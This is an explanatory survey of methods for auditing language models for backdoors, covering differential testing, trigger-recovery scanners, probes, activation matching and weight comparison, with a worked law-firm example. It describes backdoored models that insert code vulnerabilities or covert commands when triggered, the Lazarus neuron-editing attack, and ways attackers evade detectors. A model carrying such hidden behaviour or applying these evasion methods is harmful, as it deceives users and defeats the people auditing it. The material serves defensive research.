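In differential testing, the auditor gives a model the same task in two settings that differ in one respect and compares the outputs. Any large difference that the change shouldn't cause is suspicious, so the test doesn't require the model to report a backdoor or even the auditor to define bad behaviour.

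Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, used this design on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had trained it to write secure code when it seemed to be working alone and to add a vulnerability when the prompt suggested that other AI agents were involved. They tested the model on 18 new programming tasks in each of several settings, running each task six times, for 108 runs per setting.

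| Setting described in the prompt | Human review promised? | Code with a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Yes | 0% |
| One agent | No | 0% |
| One agent, with multi-agent jargon | Yes | 0% |
| Several agents | Yes | 97% |
| Several agents | No | About 100% |

The extra settings rule out other explanations. The jargon alone had no effect, so the trigger wasn't a set of words. The model also wrote vulnerable code when the prompt promised human review, so it wasn't just misbehaving when unsupervised. The original model wrote almost no vulnerable code in any setting. The trigger also worked with five kinds of multi-agent cue absent from the training data.

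Wang and Mannby then showed another model 36 unlabelled outputs from a mix of settings and asked whether there was a hidden policy. It answered yes in all ten trials on the backdoored model and in nine of ten on the clean one, so its answers barely distinguished the two. When asked to name the trigger, it correctly named the presence of other agents in nine of ten trials on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. Auditors should therefore always have to name the condition they suspect, so that someone can check it on new tasks. This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew the trigger and made sure that the sample included both settings.

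The security company CrowdStrike applied the same idea to DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the company's researchers gave the model programming requests containing details unrelated to the code. They ran 50 tasks with 121 variations, five times each, for 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases normally and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

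This bias doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor, since a model can pick it up from ordinary training data. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. An auditor needs about 410 runs in each setting for an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 19% to 27.2%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Testing 121 variations at that threshold also produces about six false alarms, so the auditor has to repeat the test for every variation that stands out.

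### Covering combinations of settings

A trigger may require several conditions at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If the law firm picks ten features of the setting, each with two values, that shouldn't affect whether a summary mentions the termination penalty, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. NIST (2019) uses the same numbers in a tutorial on testing ordinary software, where engineers cover every combination of values for any two or three features instead of for all ten.

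Six settings are enough to cover every pair. In the first, all ten features have their usual value. For each feature, the table shows which of the other five settings use its alternative value.

| Feature | Usual value | Alternative value | Settings with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | This year | Next year | 2, 3, 4 |
| Contract language | English | French | 2, 3, 5 |
| Client | Person | Company | 2, 3, 6 |
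| Counterparty | Invented name | Real name | 2, 4, 5 |
| System prompt | No firm named | Firm named | 2, 4, 6 |
| User | Associate | Partner | 2, 5, 6 |
| Source of text | Pasted in | Fetched by software | 3, 4, 5 |
| Other AI agents | None | Mentioned | 3, 4, 6 |
| Summary format | Prose | Table | 3, 5, 6 |
| Contract status | Draft | Signed | 4, 5, 6 |

Every feature has its usual value in setting 1. Each feature takes its alternative value in three of the other five settings, so any two features must both have their alternative values in at least one setting. No two features have the same three settings, so there is also a setting where only the first has its alternative value and one where only the second does.

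If the firm uses 50 contracts and each summary takes 20 seconds, testing the six settings takes 300 summaries and about an hour and 40 minutes. Testing all 1,024 combinations would take 51,200 summaries and almost 12 days. If the penalty disappears in one of the settings, the firm can change that setting's six alternative values back one at a time to see which ones the backdoor needs.

The six settings can miss triggers that depend on three features. Next year's date, a French contract and a signed contract never occur together in them, so a backdoor that needs all three would stay hidden. The same is true of 30 of the 120 possible groups of three alternative values. Covering every combination of three features takes 13 settings, according to LogiGear Magazine. Running them would take about three and a half hours of summaries, which is short enough that the firm may as well do it, although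 a trigger with four conditions could still escape.

The design also covers only the features and values that somebody chose to list. The law firm's actual trigger is one leasing company, so the "real name" setting reveals it only if the firm happens to use that company's name. If the firm has 500 counterparties, pairing each name with both values of every other feature takes at least 1,000 settings.

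## Scanning a model's internals for an unknown trigger

An auditor who has a model's files can observe its internal activity as it processes text, as well as read its answers. In the hardest version of the task, the auditor has only the files, with no trusted copy of the original model, no training data and no knowledge of the trigger or payload. The auditor must decide whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, recover a working trigger. A working trigger is much more useful than a warning score because anyone can test it by adding it to the start of a few prompts.

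### Why trigger inversion worked for classifiers

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected output and searches for the input that causes it. For a classifier, *BadLLM-TG* (2026) writes the search as

p̂ = arg min_p E[ L(M(G(x; p)), ŷ) ]

Here M is the suspect model, G is a generator with parameters p that adds a candidate trigger to the input x, and ŷ is the label the attacker may want. The loss L is low when M outputs ŷ, and E averages the loss over many inputs. The best p gives a trigger that makes M output ŷ for nearly every input.

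The search needs a value for ŷ, the target output, before it can start. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, runs one search per label, so ten labels take ten searches. A large enough patch can make the classifier output almost any label, but the backdoored label needs an unusually small patch, which is how the method identifies it.

A language model has no short list of labels. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token sequences, any of which could be the payload, and a payload such as insecure code or a missing clause isn't a single fixed sequence. Searching for the trigger is also harder in text than in pictures, because an optimiser can adjust a pixel a little at a time but can't change a token gradually.

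Older inversion methods are unreliable even on language models used as classifiers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several of them with its own method. They recovered a one-token trigger for only some combinations of model and dataset, and they fell much further behind the paper's method on a three-token trigger. The one-token test left out one older method, PICCOLO, because its list of candidate tokens didn't include the trigger. For models that write free text, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition where gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

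BAIT (2025) searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If the payload is a fixed text, giving the model its first token tends to make the model generate the rest, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one. The number of attempts is manageable, but the method works only when the payload is always the same.

### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to avoid searching the vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models they studied had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. Their four-step scanner gets the model to write those examples out, then looks for the trigger in them.

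The scanner first has the model write a user's message, the same technique that helped auditors in AuditBench, by giving it an input that stops right after the marker that opens the user's message. The scanner does this 510 times with different decoding settings, which are the rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the most likely token, nine follow several continuations in parallel, and 500 sample at random with various temperatures and cut-offs. Many outputs reproduce a poisoned example in full. When the payload was a fixed sentence, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. When it was insecure code, the figures were 42% and 51%.

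Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. It passes only the largest group to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few prompts, measures its effect on the model, and keeps the ten most suspicious.

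Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates. For fixed payloads, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if any candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if any candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which a code-analysis tool finds a vulnerability.

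The leak is easy to produce in these models because the researchers put the same trigger in half of the training examples, about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed sentence. If an attacker used fewer poisoned examples, or worded each one differently, the model would probably leak less.

### Three signals of a trigger

The third step relies on three things that a trigger does to a backdoored model.

The first concerns attention, which in a language model sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Trigger tokens attend mostly to each other, and the tokens of the prompt after them mostly ignore the trigger. On a chart of the weights, this looks like two separate triangles. The scanner measures it with

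L_attn(x, p) = β · 1/((N − X) · X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where x is a candidate of X tokens, p is the prompt that follows it, and N is their combined length. The sum over j covers the candidate's tokens, from 1 to X, and the sum over i covers the prompt's tokens, from X + 1 to N. Āᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over a chosen set of layers, and β is a constant, set to 1 in the experiments. A low value is suspicious.

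For example, a five-token candidate before a 15-token prompt makes 75 pairs of tokens. If every prompt token gives the candidate 30% of its attention, the sum is 15 × 0.3 = 4.5, and dividing by 75 gives 0.06. If every prompt token gives it only 2%, the result is 0.004. A clean model might also give little attention to a phrase unrelated to the prompt, so this measure isn't enough by itself.

The second signal is a fall in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. A trigger that makes the model output one fixed sentence brings entropy close to zero. Entropy also falls when the model stops immediately or repeats one token, so the scanner penalises candidate triggers that cause either.

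The third is divergence from the normal output. The scanner records the model's answer to the prompt alone, then calculates how probable that answer would be with the candidate trigger placed before the prompt. A real trigger makes the normal answer very improbable.

The scanner adds up the three measures, with weights that depend on the payload. For the fixed sentence, entropy counted for 0.6 and the other two for 0.2 each. For insecure code, attention counted for 0.6. The final test also differed, and the prompts for insecure code were programming tasks from the dataset the researchers had used to plant the backdoor. The researchers therefore used some knowledge of the payload, although the paper says the method assumes none. An auditor could run both versions, but would need to devise a new final test for a third kind of payload.

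### Detection rates by task and model

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 backdoored models, 45 of their own and two published by others. The triggers and payloads follow the *Sleeper Agents* experiment: a fixed marker triggers the hostile sentence, and a stated year triggers the insecure code.

| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 5 |
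| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two published models, 7B and 13B | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 | 2 |

In total, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) that produced the fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence), which would be far too high for a site that hosts thousands of models. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because a harmless phrase about training as a doctor made its answers unusually similar.

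A person might have caught three of the five backdoored models that the scanner missed on the fixed sentence. In those three, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the payload instead of the trigger. Putting it in front of a prompt changed nothing, so the scanner passed the model. But anyone reading the leaked text would have seen a hostile sentence repeated many times. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the leaked outputs as well as the verdict. In the other two misses, the trigger wasn't among the fragments the scanner selected.

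The five-out-of-six result for insecure code is weaker than it appears. In one of the five, the scan found a scrap of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. The researchers count it as an approximate trigger, but it might also be a phrase that leads any model to write riskier code. The reported results for clean models cover only the fixed-sentence test, so they don't show how often that happens.

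Varied payloads are harder to detect because all three signals get weaker. A model that always answers with the same sentence can ignore the prompt, but a model that writes insecure code still has to process the task, so its prompt tokens are more likely to attend to everything before them. Its output is also still fairly unpredictable, because there are many ways to write insecure code. Finally, the last step has to recognise the payload even though no two outputs are the same.

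The law firm's backdoor would be even harder to detect. A summariser has to attend to the parties' names in any contract, the summaries would vary as much as before, and they would differ only in missing one sentence. No published result suggests that the scanner would find it.

The scanner did beat two recent alternatives on the fixed sentence. BAIT found between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models, depending on the family, but didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest one, Gemma 3, whose vocabulary is especially large (about 262,000 tokens). BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models, but the paper lists 6 and 12, so the comparison may be slightly off. ICLScan, which must be given the payload, found between 0% and 67%.

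### Why an approximate trigger is often enough

The scanner often recovered only part of the trigger, or the trigger with other text attached, but these candidates usually activated the backdoor just as well. In one Llama model, the candidate shared only one punctuation mark with the real trigger and still produced the payload every time.

The likely reason is that the training data did not require an exact match. Every poisoned example contained the whole trigger and no clean example contained any of it, so a model could have fitted the data perfectly by responding to one distinctive piece. The learned trigger seems to vary between models. Some reacted to one particular token, others to phrases with a similar meaning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similarly inexact triggers in backdoored Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters.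 Moving the trigger to the middle or end of the prompt made little difference, and words other than the original trigger also set off the payload.

This makes the auditor's search much smaller, though sometimes still too large for blind guessing. If one token is enough, an auditor can try a whole vocabulary of 32,000 in about nine hours at one second each. If the model needs any three of five tokens, random guessing takes around 500 billion attempts on average, so the auditor needs memorised text to make the search practical.

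An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model to answer normally when an input nearly matches the trigger. This narrows the range of inputs that activate the backdoor, as adversarial training sometimes does. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it. The scanner could still succeed if the model leaked the exact trigger.

### Probes that predict the payload

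A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Anthropic, tests probes on the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long vector of numbers. The researchers gave the model two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "yes". They took the vector at the last token of each text, from a layer halfway through the model, and subtracted one from the other:

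d = h("no") − h("yes")

The score of a new prompt x is then d · h(x), the inner product of this direction with the prompt's vector. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave. The researchers used no examples of the trigger or payload to build d, and they can compute the score without having the model write an answer.

On the model that writes insecure code in one year and secure code in another, this score had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The score stayed low for questions unrelated to code, even with the trigger year in the prompt, so it tracked what the model was about to do and not just the date. The method also worked on other base models and on the hostile-sentence backdoor. On the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the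 scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

Even so, an AUROC of 99.3% means that, on average, 0.7% of ordinary prompts score higher than a triggered one. In a service that receives 100,000 ordinary prompts a day, that is 700 prompts.

The researchers suspected that the method worked so well partly because of how they had made the models. Questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to bad behaviour gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Such results are possible only if the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts is one of the largest differences in the model's activity. In the middle layers, it was the main way the vectors for programming questions varied. Training a model on thousands of examples with a sharp switch between two behaviours may well create a signal of that size. Anthropic says that a model that became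 deceptive on its own might not have such a signal.

As with *Sleeper Agents*, that doubt matters less to a buyer who fears a deliberate attacker. But like most image detectors, a probe can't find a trigger that nobody enters. It takes little enough compute to run on every prompt in a live service, or on a very long list of guessed triggers. Attackers may also be able to evade it by keeping a model's internal activity close to the original model's, as in ToxScreen, though ToxScreen didn't test this kind of probe.

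### Steering along the same direction

If a direction d in the model's activity predicts the payload, steering, which means pushing the activity the opposite way, might stop it. At some layer, the software replaces the activity vector h with h − αd, where α sets the strength of the push, and leaves the parameters unchanged. This would be convenient because the operator wouldn't need to know the trigger.

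In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues scanned 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters for unknown triggers. They had in mind "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the internal direction responsible for refusals. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, most of them uploaded by individuals. Abliteration itself changes a model's parameters, so a buyer can't tell just from a difference from the original whether somebody also added a backdoor.

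The researchers built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering setting turned off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but it is of little use to someone who already knows the trigger. Multiple-choice benchmarks could also miss damage to written answers, so an operator who tries this should read some of the model's output after steering.

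*Ghost Hunt* tested removal, not detection, so it doesn't contradict the 99.3% figure. A direction can correlate with the payload without causing it. Another reason for caution is that a direction's effect at one strength is a poor guide to its effect at a higher one. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that made a model do four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards their own task but together steered towards an unrelated one.

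### Matching a clean model's activity to the suspect's

A trigger defined by its meaning, such as a topic, has no fixed string for a scanner to recover. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the payload. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably uncovers the backdoor.

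In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) set the more modest goal of finding the trigger's neighbourhood. Their method needs a clean public model, called the anchor, in addition to the suspect's files, but the anchor doesn't have to be the model that the suspect was made from.

The auditor fine-tunes the anchor on thousands of ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and scores each one by

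s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ^anchor(x), hₗ^suspect(x)))

The sum runs over the layers l, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. A high score means the suspect is doing something the anchor didn't learn to imitate.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, among others. The table gives the average scores of prompts that contain the trigger and of near misses, which resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor. Scores are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and a score above 1.6 would be in the top 5% of those prompts.

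| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| User is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| User makes openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User is in acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| User works for the federal government and asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Fixed marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines of Shakespeare around the request | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Memorised suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
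| Memorised suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Prompts that only partly match the trigger matter most, since an auditor doesn't have the ones that fully match it. In the Harry Potter model, questions that merely mentioned the books scored about 6, and messages from people obsessed with some other series scored about 3. Neither kind activated the payload, but together they suggest what the trigger is. For the two-part trigger about government employees, each part appeared separately among the high-scoring prompts.

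Near misses didn't stand out for the racist-remark or distressed-user triggers. The researchers still report success on both, because hostile racist remarks and news of a parent's death scored highly in their general collection of prompts. Those prompts probably meet the trigger condition, so they test the trigger itself rather than prompts close to it. The score is still useful because it reveals a problem that someone skimming the answers might miss.

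The general collection had 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier. The method also ranks the groups without determining whether the model has a backdoor. Any model, clean or not, has 26 groups in its top 5%, so somebody has to read them and decide whether they have anything in common.

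Scanning mostly fails to find triggers that have no meaning. In the two models with a memorised suffix, the top groups of prompts were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar things. This showed that somebody had changed how the models refuse, but gave no clue to the suffix. The fixed marker was an exception. It contains an ordinary English word, and prompts about the same idea ranked first.

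The results also depend heavily on the choice of anchor. Checking two of the Qwen models against a Llama anchor gave the triggered prompts scores of only 3 to 4. For the model that responds to distress, the ten groups ranked highest by this score included nothing relevant.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep the suspect's activity close to the anchor's. This weakened the backdoor, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But in one setting, the group about Harry Potter fell from 1st place to 31st, just outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which would be enough for many attackers.

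The same model gives some idea of how much memorised text can reveal to an auditor when the trigger is a topic. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, in many different wordings. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples from it with no prompt, a simpler version of the scanner's first step, and only one was related to the backdoor. But their own scoring method ranked that sample second out of the 512, so the two methods may work well together.

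### Choosing a method

The methods differ a good deal in what they need and in what their developers tried them on.

| Method | Reference model | Cost per suspect | Not tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | None | 510 generations and a few runs per candidate, with no training | Topics, styles and other triggers without a fixed string; backdoors planted in pretraining; image and speech models |
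| Probe (Anthropic) | None, though a clean model helps to show what no signal looks like | Two short texts, then one run per prompt | Triggers other than a stated year or a fixed marker; models trained to hide from probes |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean model, preferably of the same family | One short fine-tuning run, then one run of each model per prompt | Dates and company names; models outside the range of 7 to 9 billion parameters |

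None of them works through a hosted service that returns only text. Microsoft adds that its scanner may miss fingerprints, which are triggers a developer plants to identify its own model.

The law firm could begin with the scanner, which needs the least preparation, and have someone read the leaked text. If that turns up nothing, the firm can test names faster by using internal scores. With 500 counterparties and ten contracts for each, generating 5,000 summaries at 20 seconds each takes about 28 hours. Activation matching scores the same contracts without generating summaries, which takes about 42 minutes at half a second per contract once the anchor is ready. The firm can then generate summaries for only the 25 highest-scoring names, which takes less than an hour and a half, and check them for the missing penalty.

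## Comparing a model with its declared original

Many downloaded models are altered versions of another model, which the publisher usually names. A trusted copy of that original, called a reference model, makes an audit much easier. The parameters that produce a payload are in the file even when nobody enters the trigger, so the auditor can look for the publisher's changes by comparing the two models, without first guessing the trigger.

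### From download to difference

A comparison takes five steps:

1. Check the file's hash and digital signature.
2. Get the declared base model from its own publisher, not from whoever uploaded the suspect, and check that file too.
3. Subtract the base's parameters from the suspect's, one table of weights at a time.
4. Look at how the differences are distributed across the tables and across the rows within each table.
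5. Test the parts that stand out.

If the suspect model is a compressed copy, the auditor has to compress the original in the same way before subtracting its parameters, because rounding alone changes nearly every parameter.

A hash is only as trustworthy as its source. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file is no evidence that the model behaves well. A signature adds proof of who released the file, and a signed manifest can also record which base model the makers started from and how they fine-tuned it. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi et al., 2026) recommends two schemes for this: C2PA, a standard first developed for photographs and video, and AIBOM, a parts list for AI systems. Neither shows that a model is safe, because the signature will still be valid if an insider edits the weights before the company signs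 them.

For the fourth step, the auditor can measure how unusual the change to each row is. In many tables, a row holds the weights of one neuron. If Δᵢ is the change to row i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the sizes of all the changes in the table, then

zᵢ = (‖Δᵢ‖ − m) / s

Suppose a table has 12,000 rows. Fine-tuning has changed each row by about 0.10, give or take 0.02, and an attacker has changed seven of them by 3. The average change rises only from 0.100 to 0.102, but the changes to those seven rows are about 40 standard deviations above it, using the standard deviation across all 12,000 rows. The weight-drift measure from SilentCall would miss them because seven rows out of 12,000 can add at most 0.0006 to it, far less than harmless fine-tuning did.

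If a row stands out, the auditor can look for clues to the trigger in the inputs that activate that neuron, and for clues to the payload in the tokens it makes the model more likely to write. If the publisher claims to have changed nothing, any difference is reason enough to discard the file and use the original.

### Lazarus: a backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft developed Lazarus, the attack on dormant neurons that TechRadar reported on. It needs no retraining, only write access to the stored weights. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access. A company's own models are therefore exposed as well as downloaded ones.

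Each neuron has some weights that determine when it activates and others that determine what it then adds to the model's prediction. Dormant neurons add so little that switching them off hardly changes the output. Lazarus rewrites the weights of a few dormant neurons near the end of the model so that they activate one after another when the trigger is present. Each neuron pushes the model to write one token of the payload, so a payload of seven tokens takes about seven neurons. Seven tokens are enough for a command that downloads and runs a longer script, which then has all the agent's permissions. The trigger can be in the user's request or in something the agent reads while working.

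The researchers adjusted the chosen neurons using recorded agent sessions. The table shows the attack success rate by model and number of sessions for a trigger that appears while the agent is working.

| Model | Neurons changed | Sessions used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
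| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The attack also worked on a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters. These rates come from a rather artificial test, where the researchers supplied the earlier payload tokens and checked whether the model predicted the next one. When the 8B model wrote freely, the payload still appeared in about 99% of triggered sessions. For one of the two kinds of trigger, it also appeared in three of 2,169 sessions that didn't contain the trigger.

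The edit was hard to detect from benchmark scores because the differences could easily be due to chance. The original 27B model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions each completed 37. On two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, the edited models' accuracy was at most 4.2 percentage points lower than the original's.

Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code came up with the core idea by itself in February 2026. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique when the researchers published it in November. *TrojanMaxxing*, also from November, found that off-the-shelf AI agents can also plant backdoors in vision-language models by editing their weights.

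### Finding the edit with and without the original

Lazarus is about the easiest backdoor to find when the original model is available. It changes three vectors (lists of weights) per neuron, so a seven-neuron edit leaves 21 altered vectors in a model otherwise identical to its base. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to a great many vectors.

The edited neurons can look odd even without a reference, because each has to override the rest of the model's prediction. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where every payload token has one neuron. Under some simplifying assumptions, each edited neuron must satisfy

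‖g‖ · ‖u‖ · ‖d‖ ≥ γ / √(Σₚ ‖hₚ‖⁴)

where g and u are the vectors that control the neuron's activation, d is the vector it writes, and hₚ is its input when the model is about to write payload token p. The number γ measures how strong and how distinct the pushes towards the payload tokens are. A strong push therefore requires large weights somewhere in the neuron. An attacker can weaken this guarantee by using more neurons. With N of them, the minimum size that the proof guarantees for the largest product shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

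The researchers tested detection without a reference on 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. They first gave each model to two AI agents, which could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours. The table shows the agents' verdicts as percentages.

| Auditor | Models | Edited | Clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8 | 0.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
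| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1 | 41.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9 | 93.2 | 4.9 |

When either agent reported an edit, that was strong evidence of one, but GPT-6 Astra never judged a model unedited, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged 47 edited models unedited. Frontier agents can detect the threat only some of the time, although Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents it as detectable by them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, is more careful, saying in Pogorelec's article that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

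The researchers built a faster detector with the help of AI agents. It combines five measurements of the last layer's neurons, and it flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and three of 31 clean ones (9.7%). Two of the measurements came from an AI's analysis of edited models, and the other three came from the researchers' knowledge of how Lazarus works. The first two alone caught as many edited models but flagged 32.3% of the clean ones.

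The 91.4% is probably too high an estimate for an unfamiliar attack. The researchers randomly split the edited models, 19 versions of each of six edits, between training and testing, so the detector had almost certainly trained on close variants of the models it was tested on.

### When the backdoor came with fine-tuning

Direct editing typically makes large changes to a few rows, while a backdoor trained into the model looks much more like ordinary fine-tuning. Tanveer compared three altered copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the original.

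| How the copy was altered | Tables of weights changed | Highest z of any row |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 196 | 14.1 |

The test flagged all three, so an outlier alone doesn't show malice. A simple version of the memorised-text scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues did better on the poisoned copy, which wrote out its payload in 31 of 39 samples. The directly edited copy never wrote out its payload, so the two methods are worth using together.

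For a fine-tuned model, the auditor has to find out what the change does. One way is to split the difference between two tables of weights into its main parts:

ΔW = Σₖ σₖ · uₖ · vₖᵀ

Here vₖ is an input pattern to which the table now responds differently, uₖ is what the table adds to its output in response, and σₖ is the strength of the effect. Comparing each uₖ and vₖ with the model's word vectors gives ranked lists of words. The lists for uₖ may reveal the payload, and those for vₖ the trigger.

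Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Their best method listed a word naming the payload in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. They knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it in the list. The input side ranked the trigger first or second when the payload didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked the trigger just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The input-side list therefore shows what a model has learned to detect, which may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

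That could still help the law firm. A missing penalty clause leaves no telltale word on the output side, but the leasing company's name might appear on the input side. The firm could then write test contracts with that name. Nobody seems to have tried this on a backdoor that only omits something.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses directions from the weight difference to monitor live prompts. The method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Like a probe, it can flag a trigger only after someone enters it.

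In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model read the word lists. This reviewer received a one-page summary of the weight change and a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The backdoor made a 270-million-parameter model write code that contacted the wrong web host. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. In 12 tries, it never found a backdoor that changed only one character of the host's name.

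A comparison that required fewer resources did at least as well. Bulut ran the base and the suspect on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that were more likely under the suspect. With this list, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, presumably because the backdoor made its host name a little more likely even without the trigger.

Attackers can remove that trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to give the payload's words no extra probability on clean inputs. This defeated comparisons of outputs and internal activity, but hardly affected their best method for comparing weights. They could also defeat the weight methods by reordering the neurons within each layer. This doesn't change the model's outputs, but subtracting the base model's weights then compares neurons with the wrong counterparts. No method they tested worked against both tricks, so an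 auditor should compare outputs or activity as well as weights. Matching up the neurons before subtracting might also undo the reordering.

### Differences in internal activity

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of finding a backdoor from the internal activity of a suspect model and its base. The suspect, a 360-million-parameter model, wrote insecure database code when the context gave a certain year. Both methods use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activity vector as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. One method gives the autoencoder the difference between the two models' vectors, and the other, called a crosscoder, gives it both vectors side by side.

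Kumar scored the best feature from each method by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false-positive rate. The difference method scored about 0.40 in every test, while the crosscoder scored about 0.02 or less in seven of the eight. The difference method's best feature responded to no untriggered samples in most of the tests, but it detected only 25% of the triggered ones.

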